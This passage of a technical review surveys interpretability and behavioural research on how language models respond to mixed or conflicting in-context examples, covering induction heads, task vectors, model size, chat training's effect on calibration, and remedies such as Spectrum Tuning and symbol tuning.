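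A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates the list of numbers at every position in the text. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each computing its own weighted average of information from different positions. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something, such as which rule a prompt follows, from the activations at one layer. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer, which gives the next-token distribution the model would produce if processing stopped there.

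Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) explain in *Overthinking the Truth* that a probe's success often shows little, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. The logit lens detects only information in the form that the model's output step reads. Neither method shows what causes an answer. To test that, researchers either ablate a component, usually by setting its output to zero, or patch it by replacing its activations with those from another prompt.

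### Induction heads and copying

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a copying mechanism made of two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the next position. The second, the induction head, searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head makes "sat" more likely.

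Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads, including those that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning. They have strong causal evidence for small networks with only attention layers, but mainly correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted these sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

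Literal copying can't solve the "3@7" prompt. The current token is the final equals sign, and the tokens after the eight earlier equals signs are 5, 1, 9, 6, 2, 8, 4 and 5. An induction head that weighted them equally would favour 5, which appears twice, and wouldn't favour 3 or 7 at all. When Xiong and colleagues mixed the two copying tasks with addition, the models gave nearly all the probability to the three correct answers, so they must have done more than repeat earlier outputs.

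A more abstract kind of copying could work, in which an attention head takes the relation between an example's input and output, such as "repeat the first number", and applies it to the query. The result would depend on how much weight the head gave each example.

| What the head copies | Support for 3 | Support for 7 | Support for other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier outputs, weighted equally | 0 | 0 | 100% |
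| Relations, weighted equally | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Relations, each line counting half as much as the next one | 48% | 52% | 0 |
| The relation in the last line only | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A model that copies relations from the examples, giving each example equal weight, is hard to distinguish from one that weighs two rules by the share of examples that follow each. The two views therefore disagree partly about how a model distributes attention over the examples.

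Equal weights would still not guarantee matching, because heads add to logits rather than to probabilities. Suppose 3 and 7 are the only possible answers, and a simple copying head adds *s* to an answer's logit when all the lines support it. In the six-to-two list, it adds 0.75*s* to the logit of 3 and 0.25*s* to the logit of 7. The probability of 3 is then 0.75 if *s* is 2.2, but 0.92 if *s* is 5. A value of *s* that produces matching at one mixture ratio can also fail to do so at others. With *s* at 2.2, a list in which all eight lines copied the first number would give 3 a probability of only 0.90, whereas matching would give 1.

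### Task vectors

If a model represents a rule separately from the examples, researchers should be able to move that representation to another prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task vector as a single vector that condenses the task shown by the examples. Researchers run a prompt with examples and save the activations at its final position in a chosen layer. They then insert this vector while the model processes a query without examples. If the model performs the task, the vector must contain enough information to specify it.

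Xiong and colleagues compared task vectors from single-task and mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B. One set of tasks was the two copying rules and addition, and the other was translating numbers into French, German and Italian. When a prompt contained equal numbers of examples of all three tasks in a set, its vector lay near the middle of the three single-task vectors. When it mixed two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between those tasks' vectors. The positions also correlated strongly with the mixture ratio.

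This supports the idea that the model combines representations of the tasks, but the plots show only two dimensions, which the researchers chose to separate the tasks as clearly as possible. A mixed prompt could also move the activations in a direction that the plots don't show.

The researchers then tested whether a combined vector was enough to produce a blend of answers. They took the vectors for the two copying tasks, averaged them with weights λ and 1 − λ, and inserted the result while the model processed a new query:

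$$V_\lambda=\lambda V_{\text{first}}+(1-\lambda)V_{\text{second}}$$

The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, and the balance changed with λ. A mixture of German and Italian translation also worked. But compared with prompts with mixed examples, the probabilities followed λ less linearly, and more probability went to irrelevant outputs. In the translation test, irrelevant outputs had a large total probability, although the German and Italian answers were still usually the two most likely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaged task vectors can produce a blend of answers but do not fully explain it. Real examples may give the network information that a single vector at one layer leaves out.

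### Averages that follow the evidence

An average of task vectors is consistent with both of the first two views, but they differ on how the vectors are weighted. In the list where six examples follow the first-number rule and two don't, that rule gets 75 per cent of the weight under matching. It gets almost all the weight from an observer who assumes that the list follows one rule with 10 per cent errors.

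Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, could check the weights against the correct Bayesian values because they trained small transformers on artificial data. In one experiment, each sequence recorded the rolls of one of several biased dice. In the main tests there were three dice, and therefore three tasks. In the middle layers, the activations were close to

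$$\text{overall mean}+\sum_k \beta_k\,\theta_k+\text{a part for the latest token}$$

where θₖ is the task vector for die *k* and the weights βₖ add up to one. As the sequence grew, the weights closely followed the Bayesian probability of each die. Similar results held for two other kinds of data.

When the researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the network's predictions moved closer to the corresponding mixture of the three dice, with the KL divergence from that mixture falling from 0.11 to 0.03. This is good causal evidence for the second view, but only for small networks and sequences that each came from a single source.

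The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues used the persona data from Bigelow and colleagues' experiments to build task vectors for three personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the number of statements by one persona in a prompt increased from 0 to 128, that persona's weight rose from one third to 0.95. They had no correct posterior to compare this with, and they did not alter these weights to see whether the answers changed. All the statements in a prompt also supported the same persona.

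As with output probabilities, unequal mixtures of examples separate the two views better than even ones. If a Bayesian observer assumes one rule, a 75 to 25 split with rare errors would put its vector almost exactly at the majority task. Xiong and colleagues report that the vector's position correlates with the mixture ratio, which favours blending, at least over an observer who is confident that there is only one rule.

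A mixed prompt might also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Yan and colleagues trained networks on many tasks and then tested them on new ones. On the new tasks, the activations moved into directions nearly perpendicular to the main task vectors. Disrupting those directions removed 85 to nearly 100 per cent of the benefit of context on new tasks, but at most 4 per cent on the main training tasks. The two-dimensional plots of mixed prompts could not show a similar shift, even if one occurred.

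### Why an internal average need not match the mixture ratio

Even if the weights inside a model exactly match the shares of the examples, the output probabilities may not. Because the network's output step is linear, averaging two final activations averages their logits, which, as Backour shows, gives a geometric mean of the probabilities instead of an ordinary average. Suppose again that 3 and 7 are the only possible answers, and that each copying rule alone gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. If *w* is the weight on the first-number rule, the log-odds of 3 are

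$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\ln 99-(1-w)\ln 99=(2w-1)\ln 99$$

The gap between the two kinds of average depends on the weight.

| Weight on the first-number rule | Average of the probabilities | Average of the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Averaging logits therefore produces an S-shaped curve that exaggerates the majority. This may help explain why inserting averaged task vectors gave a less linear relationship than using real examples. But Backour studied blended word embeddings, so applying the result to demonstrations is an inference. Xiong and colleagues also inserted their vectors before the final layer, so later layers could have distorted the mixture in other ways.

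Backour found such distortion at several depths, so it can evidently begin well before the softmax. On the preservation scale, where 1 is perfect, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.82 after the first layer, 0.46 halfway through and 0.33 at the end. Gemma-4-E4B-it's lowest reported score was 0.39, a quarter of the way through, and its score then partly recovered.

Later layers could also correct it. Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two more transformer blocks can convert a weighted average of task vectors into the matching average of the tasks' probabilities. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that pretraining produces them. Xiong and colleagues report that, with real examples, probability changes linearly with the mixture ratio. This suggests that the model either makes a correction like this or never averages the logits directly.

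### How individual examples add up

The task vector for a whole prompt has to come from its examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this with function vectors, a closely related measure that sums the output of selected attention heads at the final position. Their main results are for Gemma 2 2B. They first restricted attention so that the final position could draw on only one example and the query, which gave a separate vector for each example. They then fitted a weighted sum of these vectors to the vector from the full prompt:

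$$v_{\text{prompt}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Inserting the weighted sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

In ordinary prompts, later examples usually received more attention than earlier ones. Allowing each example to draw on earlier ones reduced this bias in prompts with ten examples but did not remove it. A model can therefore combine all the examples, as the first view holds, while weighting them by position, as the fourth view holds.

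Wang and colleagues also tested prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. For instance, an example that pairs "put" with "put" could show either the past tense or simple repetition. In one test with verb tenses, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. These three received 32 per cent of the attention when each example was processed separately, and 61 per cent when examples could draw on earlier ones. In the second case, each unambiguous example received on average more than three and a half times as much attention as an ambiguous one.

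In most of the ambiguous tasks, which examples received attention depended more on the other examples than on the query. Replacing the other examples with ones from an unrelated task disrupted the preference for clear examples, while changing the query mainly reduced the total attention on the examples. Tasks that involved capital letters were an exception. This is evidence against the idea that models mainly copy from the example most similar to the query, but the prompts tested were ambiguous rather than contradictory.

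Every line in the "3@7" prompt clearly follows one copying rule or the other, so a preference for unambiguous examples would not make the model discount the two minority lines. Because the heads they studied do not simply select one example, Wang and colleagues suggest that their weighted sum could explain the task superposition that Xiong and colleagues observed. They do not rule out competition between tasks in later layers.

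### Where the majority gains its lead

Jiao and colleagues looked for competition between rules in operator induction, the task in which one example may use a different arithmetic operator from the rest. They trained probes to detect each operator at every layer. When all the examples agreed, the probes' confidence was high for the correct operator and low for the others. When some examples followed a different rule, confidence in that rule rose well above its usual level. Both rules were most prominent in the early and middle layers.

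The probe result supports the claim that models represent more than one rule at once. But a probe can detect that one example uses subtraction even if the model doesn't treat subtraction as a possible rule for the query. The logit lens gives more direct evidence, because it shows both rules as candidate answers in the version of the task where the model names the operator.

Both names had negligible probabilities in the early layers and rose sharply in the late layers. When one example was corrupted, the two names were almost level at first, with probabilities of 0.026 and, for the corrupted operator, 0.025. At the next layer these were 0.154 and 0.126. The corrupted operator's share of the combined probability fell from 49 per cent to a final 36 per cent, mostly within a few layers of the names' first appearance.

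So the majority's advantage develops mostly after both rules have become candidates. If the final layers only read out a count of the examples, the ratio between the two names should have been roughly constant from the start. But the logit lens can misrepresent earlier layers that store information in a different form, so the near tie may partly be an artifact of the method.

Jiao and colleagues propose that the conflict arises in the early and middle layers, and that the model settles it, sometimes wrongly, in the late ones. They looked for attention heads that contribute to each stage. A vulnerability head gives a particular example a lot of attention and changes its output greatly when that example is corrupted. Its score multiplies the attention *A* by the relative change *S* in the head's output *o*:

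$$\text{score}=A\times S,\qquad S\approx\frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupted}}-o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

Susceptible heads are those whose direct contribution to the output shifts most from the correct rule towards the corrupted one. They were concentrated in the late layers, while vulnerability heads were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

Masking some of these heads improved accuracy on prompts with a corrupted example. The table gives the largest relative gain for each model when the researchers masked five, eight or ten heads.

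| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% | −0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% | −0.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% | −0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% | −0.9% |

Masking the selected heads improved accuracy by more than 10 per cent in only two of the 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads, and the average gain was 3.9 per cent. These gains are relative, so a 10 per cent improvement on an accuracy of 70 per cent would raise it to 77 per cent. Still, masking random heads lowered accuracy in every case, so the selected heads do seem to contribute to the errors, though they probably account for only a small part of them, especially in Qwen3-4B.

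The vulnerability heads are the best internal evidence that position matters. Masking them made the harm from a corrupted example depend somewhat less on its position. It also reduced the example's influence on some of the late heads, which suggests that uneven attention earlier in the network affects the final choice. The susceptible heads seem to be less specific to one task. In Qwen3-4B, operator induction and the invented-word task shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads, compared with four of their top 20 vulnerability heads.

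### False labels and late copying

Models had almost no prior preference in those tasks. Halawi and colleagues studied what happens when that preference is strong, using 14 text-classification datasets. In their main test, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way. For instance, all the positive reviews might be labeled "negative".

"Overthinking the Truth" used the logit lens to read a model's prediction at each layer and measure its accuracy. Correct and false examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers, then accuracy diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy usually rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with false examples than running the whole network, an effect the paper calls overthinking.

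The early accuracy seems to come from prior knowledge of the labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on a film-review dataset, stopping early was no longer more accurate than chance. This supports the third view for familiar labels, but only for part of the computation, because the examples later changed the result. For the "3@7" prompt, where neither rule is familiar, the early layers should contain no correct answer for the examples to overturn.

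The researchers traced much of the later change to what they call false induction heads. These heads use the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the query and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of them from GPT-J, about 1 per cent of its heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and false labels by an average of 38.9 per cent. The removal had little effect on accuracy when the labels were correct. The researchers had selected the heads using a simple artificial task, so the heads evidently copied labels in many different tasks.

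Other models gave less consistent results. Removing all the late attention heads raised accuracy with false labels from 37 to 48 per cent in GPT-J and from 42 to 46 per cent in GPT2-XL, but did not improve it in GPT-NeoX.

Halawi and colleagues also tested conflicting examples, in prompts where half the labels were false. With 40 examples, these mixed prompts lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with correct labels, while making all the labels false lowered it by 28. Removing the five heads closed only 15 per cent of the gap on average in the mixed prompts. It closed 66 per cent of the gap on poem sentiment but widened it by 20 per cent on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

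If the heads copied both correct and false labels, their effect should be smaller in a mixed prompt, because the support for each kind of label would partly cancel. A head that drew equally on every example of the right class would, in effect, count how often each label appeared with that class. These heads are evidence that late copying can override prior knowledge, but not that the model follows one example and ignores the rest.

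### Two maps in one prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?* mixed two structures in the same prompt to separate copying from inference. The task comes from Park and colleagues (2025), who placed unrelated words at the points of a hidden map. The prompt lists the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring points, and the model has to continue with a valid neighbour. Park and colleagues found that the model's activations came to resemble the map, and took this as evidence that the model had inferred the map's structure.

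Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, that the model copies steps from earlier in the walk. If one word followed another earlier, the two must be neighbours, so repeating that step always gives a valid answer. Ablating the heads that do this copying substantially reduced performance.

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating segments from two maps, a four-by-four grid and a ring of 16 words. In one version both maps used the same words, so a word could have different neighbours in different segments. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each map, they could recover both from the model's activations, in perpendicular sets of directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blended pattern.

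This is evidence that a model can hold two incompatible structures at once, which fits the first two views, but it does not show how the model weighs them. Suppose a word had appeared 40 times, and the next word was its neighbour on the grid 30 times and its neighbour on the ring 10 times. An attention head that copied each earlier successor with equal weight would favour the grid's neighbours by three to one, and so would a model that weighted the two maps by their shares of the examples.

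The researchers also found that the ring needed less context than the grid, and interpreted this as a preference for simpler structures. Their formula gives each map a starting log-odds of

$$b_{\text{map}}=b_0-\lambda\,C_{\text{map}}$$

where *C* is the length of the map's description. With only two maps, the two parameters *b*₀ and λ can fit any pair of starting values. A positive λ therefore shows only that the model started with a stronger preference for the ring, which could be due to any difference between the maps. A separate measure of how closely the activations resembled the ring also gave little support. It should have fallen as the structure emerged, but it went from 0.785 to 0.828, a change well within its margin of 0.076.

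Patching provided causal evidence. The researchers took activations from the end of a prompt based on one map and inserted them into a prompt that was based on the other map and ended with the same word. This transferred 60 per cent of the preference for the first map's neighbours at layer 16 and 99 per cent at layer 30. The layer 30 result is unsurprising because activations so close to the output already contain most of the answer.

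The researchers then looked at neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the receiving prompt. Patching at layer 26 or later made the model favour these too, so it was not just repeating steps from that prompt. But the patched activations came from another prompt, with 1,400 tokens of context, in which those steps had probably occurred many times. Induction heads could have copied the steps within that other prompt before the patch.

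The steering results are somewhat harder to explain by the model copying a particular step from the prompt. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring prompts moved the predictions 45 per cent of the way towards those for the grid, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. This suggests that the model has some general representation of which map it is following. Specific earlier steps still seem to matter, because the same vector was much less effective for neighbours that had not appeared next to the final word in the prompt.

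Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference work in parallel. That is plausible, but the patching and steering experiments used prompts with only one map each. A stronger test would mix the maps, leave some steps out of both the source and receiving prompts, and check whether patching still made those steps more likely.

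## Model size, model family and chat training

The experiments on activations mostly used one or two models each, so they can't show whether models of other sizes or from other developers would respond differently to the same prompt. Four studies compare model sizes on tasks where the answers conflict or vary at random, and their trends go in different directions. In the table, B means billion parameters and M means million.

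| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Trend as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen-1.5, 0.5B to 14B | Six number tasks mixed in one prompt | KL divergence from the shares; correct answers in the top six | Both mostly improve |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 12B (base) | Predict a coin after seeing flips | Total variation distance from the coin's bias | Little change; 12B often worse |
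| Samanta and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 3B to 70B (chat) | Predict a coin during a conversation | Gap from the Bayesian prediction | From too close to one half to too extreme |
| Samanta and colleagues | The same seven models | Infer a film viewer's type and predict a rating | Total variation distance from the Bayesian answers | Type improves, rating gets worse |
| Li and colleagues | Nine models, 8B to 397B (chat) | Revise an estimate after new coin tosses | Number of new tosses that 64 old ones are worth | No closer to 64 |

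### What changes with size

Xiong and colleagues found the clearest benefit. Their prompts each contained 60 examples with a two-digit number as input. The output was the same number, its negative, the number plus one, the number minus one, its double or its square. In one mixture, the six tasks had equal shares. In another, adding one made up half the examples and each of the other five tasks made up a tenth. In a third, three tasks made up a quarter each and the other three a twelfth each.

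Larger models usually ranked more of the six correct answers among their six most probable outputs. The exception was the mixture dominated by adding one, where the 4B model did slightly worse than the 1.8B model. The 7B and 14B models also had small KL divergences from the shares, similar across all three mixtures. The uneven mixtures make this result more convincing, because a model that gave every task a probability of one sixth regardless of the examples would have a divergence of zero from equal shares, but 0.24 from the mixture dominated by adding one and 0.14 from the alternating mixture.

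The formula that Xiong and colleagues print does not rescale the probabilities, so it probably favors the small models most. If so, rescaling would widen the gap between small and large models. Part of the gap, however, comes from differences in arithmetic ability. A 0.5B model may be unable to square 47 even when all 60 examples show squares, in which case it can't give 2,209 as much probability as it should.

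Gupta and colleagues tested how well Pythia models predict flips of a biased coin. Pythia's developers trained every size of the model on the same text. With a coin that landed heads 20 per cent of the time, showing the models more flips generally brought their predictions closer to the true bias. Size had little effect, and the 12B model was usually further from the true bias than the smaller ones. The prompts also stated the bias, but in a separate test larger Pythia models were no better than small ones at using such statements.

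In BayesBench, small chat models adjusted their coin predictions too little, and large ones often adjusted them too much. Larger models separated coins with different biases more clearly, and their predictions depended less on whether the flips arrived one at a time or all together. Results on a medical test were similarly mixed. The largest models recognised emergencies almost perfectly, but all seven models tested misclassified 54 to 95 per cent of urgent cases, often as emergencies. Larger models also tended to assign routine care to patients who needed observation.

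In the film-rating test, larger models in both families also came closer to the ideal beliefs about a viewer's type but moved further from the ideal rating prediction. From Qwen 2.5 3B to 32B, the distance from the ideal beliefs fell from 0.61 to 0.47, while the distance from the ideal prediction rose from 0.37 to 0.66.

Li and colleagues found that larger models were no better at weighing old evidence. The weight models gave to 64 tosses was wrong by an average factor of 2.1 in models with 8B to 32B parameters, and by 2.5 in models with 122B to 397B. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, for example, Llama-3.1-8B treated a record of 64 tosses as worth 21 new ones, and Qwen3.5-397B treated it as worth 27.

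### How the trends could fit together

A larger model can seem to match the shares of examples in a prompt better than a smaller one simply because it performs the tasks better. Under the weighted sum, the probability of a task's correct answer is the weight on that task multiplied by the chance of performing it correctly. Suppose two models both give squaring a weight of one sixth, but the smaller one squares correctly 30 per cent of the time and the larger one 95 per cent. They then give the correct square probabilities of 0.05 and 0.16. Dividing each model's probability on the mixed prompt by its probability on a prompt in which every example shows squaring corrects for this, giving about one sixth for both.

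Li and colleagues' results also suggest that following the shares is distinct from taking account of how many examples there are. In their three smallest models, the estimated number of heads in 100 tosses hardly reflected a record of 64 tosses. The estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B, although these models counted the heads correctly in only 5 and 7 per cent of cases. Size therefore helped the models' estimates reflect the shares, but the weight they gave the evidence came no closer to the correct value. Xiong and colleagues always used 60 examples, so their experiment could show whether models matched the shares better, but not whether they took better account of the amount of evidence.

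The benefit of size also depends on the task within a single family. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models of different sizes and at different stages of training on tasks such as copying random sequences, picking out the word at a given position and translating single words. Performance improved gradually on complex tasks but seemed to emerge abruptly on easier pattern tasks. Gaps between easy and hard versions of the same task usually persisted, and models followed patterns less well when the patterns consisted of rare tokens. Pythia's flat results on coins therefore don't mean that its larger models gain nothing from examples.

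The Pythia models are base models, while every model in BayesBench is a chat model. Samanta and colleagues link the overconfidence they found to earlier reports, including one from OpenAI on GPT-4, that training after pretraining damages calibration. They did not test base models, so their results can't show whether size or chat training made the larger models overshoot.

An experiment could separate these explanations by testing base and chat versions of one model family at four or five sizes. It would mix the two copying tasks from the "3@7" prompt, which nearly every model can do, and separately mix two tasks that small models find hard. For each pair, it would vary the mixture ratio and the number of examples, and include unanimous prompts to measure skill. If larger models are only more skilled, size should make no difference on the copying tasks, and its effect on the hard tasks should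 disappear after correcting for skill. If larger models match the shares better, the slope of log-odds against the shares should move towards 1 as size increases, even on the copying tasks. A slope that rises with the number of examples would instead suggest that models accumulate evidence. If chat training causes the overconfidence, only the chat versions should show it.

### Families of similar size

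Models of nearly the same size can have quite different preferences. On the addition prompts, Llama-3 70B leans towards digits, while Qwen-1.5 72B leans towards English words.

The discount factors that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin predictions also vary by model family. The table converts each factor into the maximum number of full-weight flips that a long list can be equivalent to.

| Model | γ, base version | γ, chat version | Flips at full weight, base | Flips at full weight, chat |
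|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

Model size is evidently a poor predictor of how quickly a model discounts old examples. Among base models, Llama-3.1-8B retains more than twice as much evidence as the similarly sized Mistral-7B. Phi-2, with only 2.7B parameters, retains 8.2 flips, almost the same as Llama and four times as many as Gemma-2-2B.

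Gupta and colleagues conclude that chat versions generally have much lower γ values than base versions, but three pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. Chat training made γ much lower for Gemma and Llama but raised it for Mistral, which reversed the order of Llama and Mistral.

A lower γ makes a model's individual predictions vary more, but it does not push them towards the majority. If the examples come in random order, the average prediction still equals the share. For a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the fitted values imply that predictions vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.11 for the base version of Llama and 0.26 for its chat version. For Mistral, chat training reduces the standard deviation from 0.19 to 0.09.

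Model families also differed at the same size in other tests. Li and colleagues measured next-toss probabilities and found that a record of 64 tosses had as much influence as 17 new tosses in Llama-3.1-8B, but only as much as 3 to 7 in Qwen3-8B. However, the prompts also differed, with the query in the user's message for Llama and in the assistant's reply for Qwen. In BayesBench, the 3B Llama and Qwen models were equally far from the ideal beliefs about a viewer's type, but Llama's rating predictions were closer to the ideal.

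### How chat training can turn matching into majority choice

Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing frequencies, whereas much of chat training rewards particular answers. A common method maximises a reward while penalising departures from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of such training:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

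Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for change. Suppose the base model matches exactly, so it answers 3 with a probability equal to its share *q* of the examples. Training then awards one point for a correct answer, and 3 is correct in a fraction *q* of such prompts. Answering 3 earns *q* points on average and answering 7 earns 1 − *q*, a difference of 2*q* − 1. After training, the log-odds of 3 are

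$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\beta(2q-1)$$

| Share of examples for 3 | Base model | After training, β = 5 | After training, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

Rewarding correct answers can therefore shift a model from answering in proportion to the examples to choosing the majority answer, even if every reward is accurate. When the examples are evenly split, the rewards favor neither answer, so a slight preference for one word or position can decide the result. The calculation assumes that training includes prompts like these, but most chat training uses other kinds of prompt, so the effect may not carry over fully.

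Some evidence suggests that instruction training doesn't always make a model concentrate its probability on one option. The GPT-3.5 version that Xiong and colleagues tested had been through instruction training, yet it still spread its probability over several tasks. By contrast, Gemma-3-27B's probabilities for the next toss were so close to all or nothing that Li and colleagues did not interpret them.

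### Spectrum Tuning

In October 2025, Sorensen and colleagues published a broader comparison of base and chat models, along with a training method meant to restore what chat training had damaged. They compared versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that require a model to adapt to new information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey from their answers to other questions.

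Across all the tasks tested that had a fixed set of answers, chat training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 comparisons, increased it in seven and made no significant difference in 33. On tests of general ability, where examples mainly prompt a model to use an ability it already has, chat training increased accuracy in eight comparisons and reduced it in two. So chat models can still use examples, but examples seem less effective at changing their predictions.

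Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on data from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings by individual people, poems and random numbers. Most training sequences describe a task and then give many examples of it in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the earlier examples. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to rely on the examples. Training makes one pass through the data, and the loss covers only the outputs.

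This rewards a spread of probability when several answers are possible, and the random order gives the model no reason to discount early examples.

The table gives the results for the survey task. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Version | Log loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 1.50 | 42.1% | 0.015 |
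| | Chat | 4.10 | 40.4% | 0.223 |
| | Spectrum | 1.36 | 42.6% | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.74 | 41.1% | 0.020 |
| | Chat | 4.35 | 40.6% | 0.191 |
| | Spectrum | 1.48 | 44.3% | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 1.57 | 41.6% | 0.012 |
| | Chat | 1.76 | 39.4% | 0.024 |
| | Spectrum | 1.42 | 41.7% | 0.005 |

Chat training lowered Gemma's accuracy only slightly but raised its log loss from 1.50 to 4.10 nats. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 0.22 to 0.017. The chat model was far too confident when it was wrong. Llama's loss rose by only 0.19 nats, so the size of the increase depends on how the developer does chat training.

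Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons on new multiple-choice tasks and tied in the other. Accuracy usually stayed the same. The tuned models had roughly the same general abilities as their base versions, and these were weaker than those of the chat versions.

Spectrum Tuning also worked on models that had already been through chat training. Averaged over the three families, the chat models' loss on multiple-choice tasks was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum models. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the chat models, the ratio fell to 1.08. Chat training therefore seems to make the ability to spread probability hard to use, but it doesn't seem to erase that ability permanently.

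None of these tests mixed two incompatible rules in one prompt. A person's survey answers can vary without contradicting each other, so the results are indirect evidence of how models respond to conflicting demonstrations. A natural next step would be to give the "3@7" prompt to the base, chat and Spectrum versions of one model.

### Training towards one side

An October 2026 study by Dierking and colleagues shows how training a model towards one answer can weaken its response to prompts that call for another. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions between two actions, each expressing one of two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 models towards one side and tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics left out of the training.

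Ordinary supervised training soon made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a value. As training continued, they became less able to follow an explicit instruction to take the opposite side. Training with rewards and preference pairs had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty for departing from the original model was weaker.

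When Dierking and colleagues asked models which action expressed the opposing value, the models often couldn't identify it on the same questions where they failed to follow the instruction, so most of the failures did not look like refusals. Training the models only to identify the matching action restored much of their ability to follow instructions and mostly left their default choices unchanged.

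This suggests that chat training may make a disfavoured rule harder for the model to recognise, as well as strengthening its prior preference for another rule. Adding examples of the disfavoured rule to a prompt with conflicting examples would then have less effect. The evidence is limited because the researchers steered the models with written instructions instead of examples, and deliberately trained them on one-sided data, whereas developers of ordinary chat models usually combine many objectives.

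### Symbol tuning, an earlier remedy

An earlier method forces models to rely on examples by removing other clues. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) further trained Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets. It removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters, so only the examples showed which label went with which kind of input.

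Symbol tuning raised average accuracy on eleven new tasks without instructions or meaningful labels from 44.2 to 52.8 per cent for the 8B model and from 58.1 to 63.6 per cent for the 540B model, compared with 42.4 per cent for random guessing. On prompts with flipped labels, it raised the share of answers that followed the examples by 26.5 points for the 8B model and 34 points for the 540B model, but on average the models still followed the flipped labels only about as often as random guessing would. The 8B model also became less accurate on tasks with normal labels, falling from 63.9 to 57.6 per cent when the prompt included instructions.

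Symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning may have opposite effects on mixed prompts, though neither study tested this. The examples in a symbol-tuning prompt normally follow one mapping, so training rewards a model for finding that mapping and applying it confidently. When the examples conflict, this could make the model more likely to choose the majority answer. Spectrum Tuning includes data that vary at random, so it should bring the model's probabilities closer to each answer's share of the examples.

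### Showing a mixture and stating one

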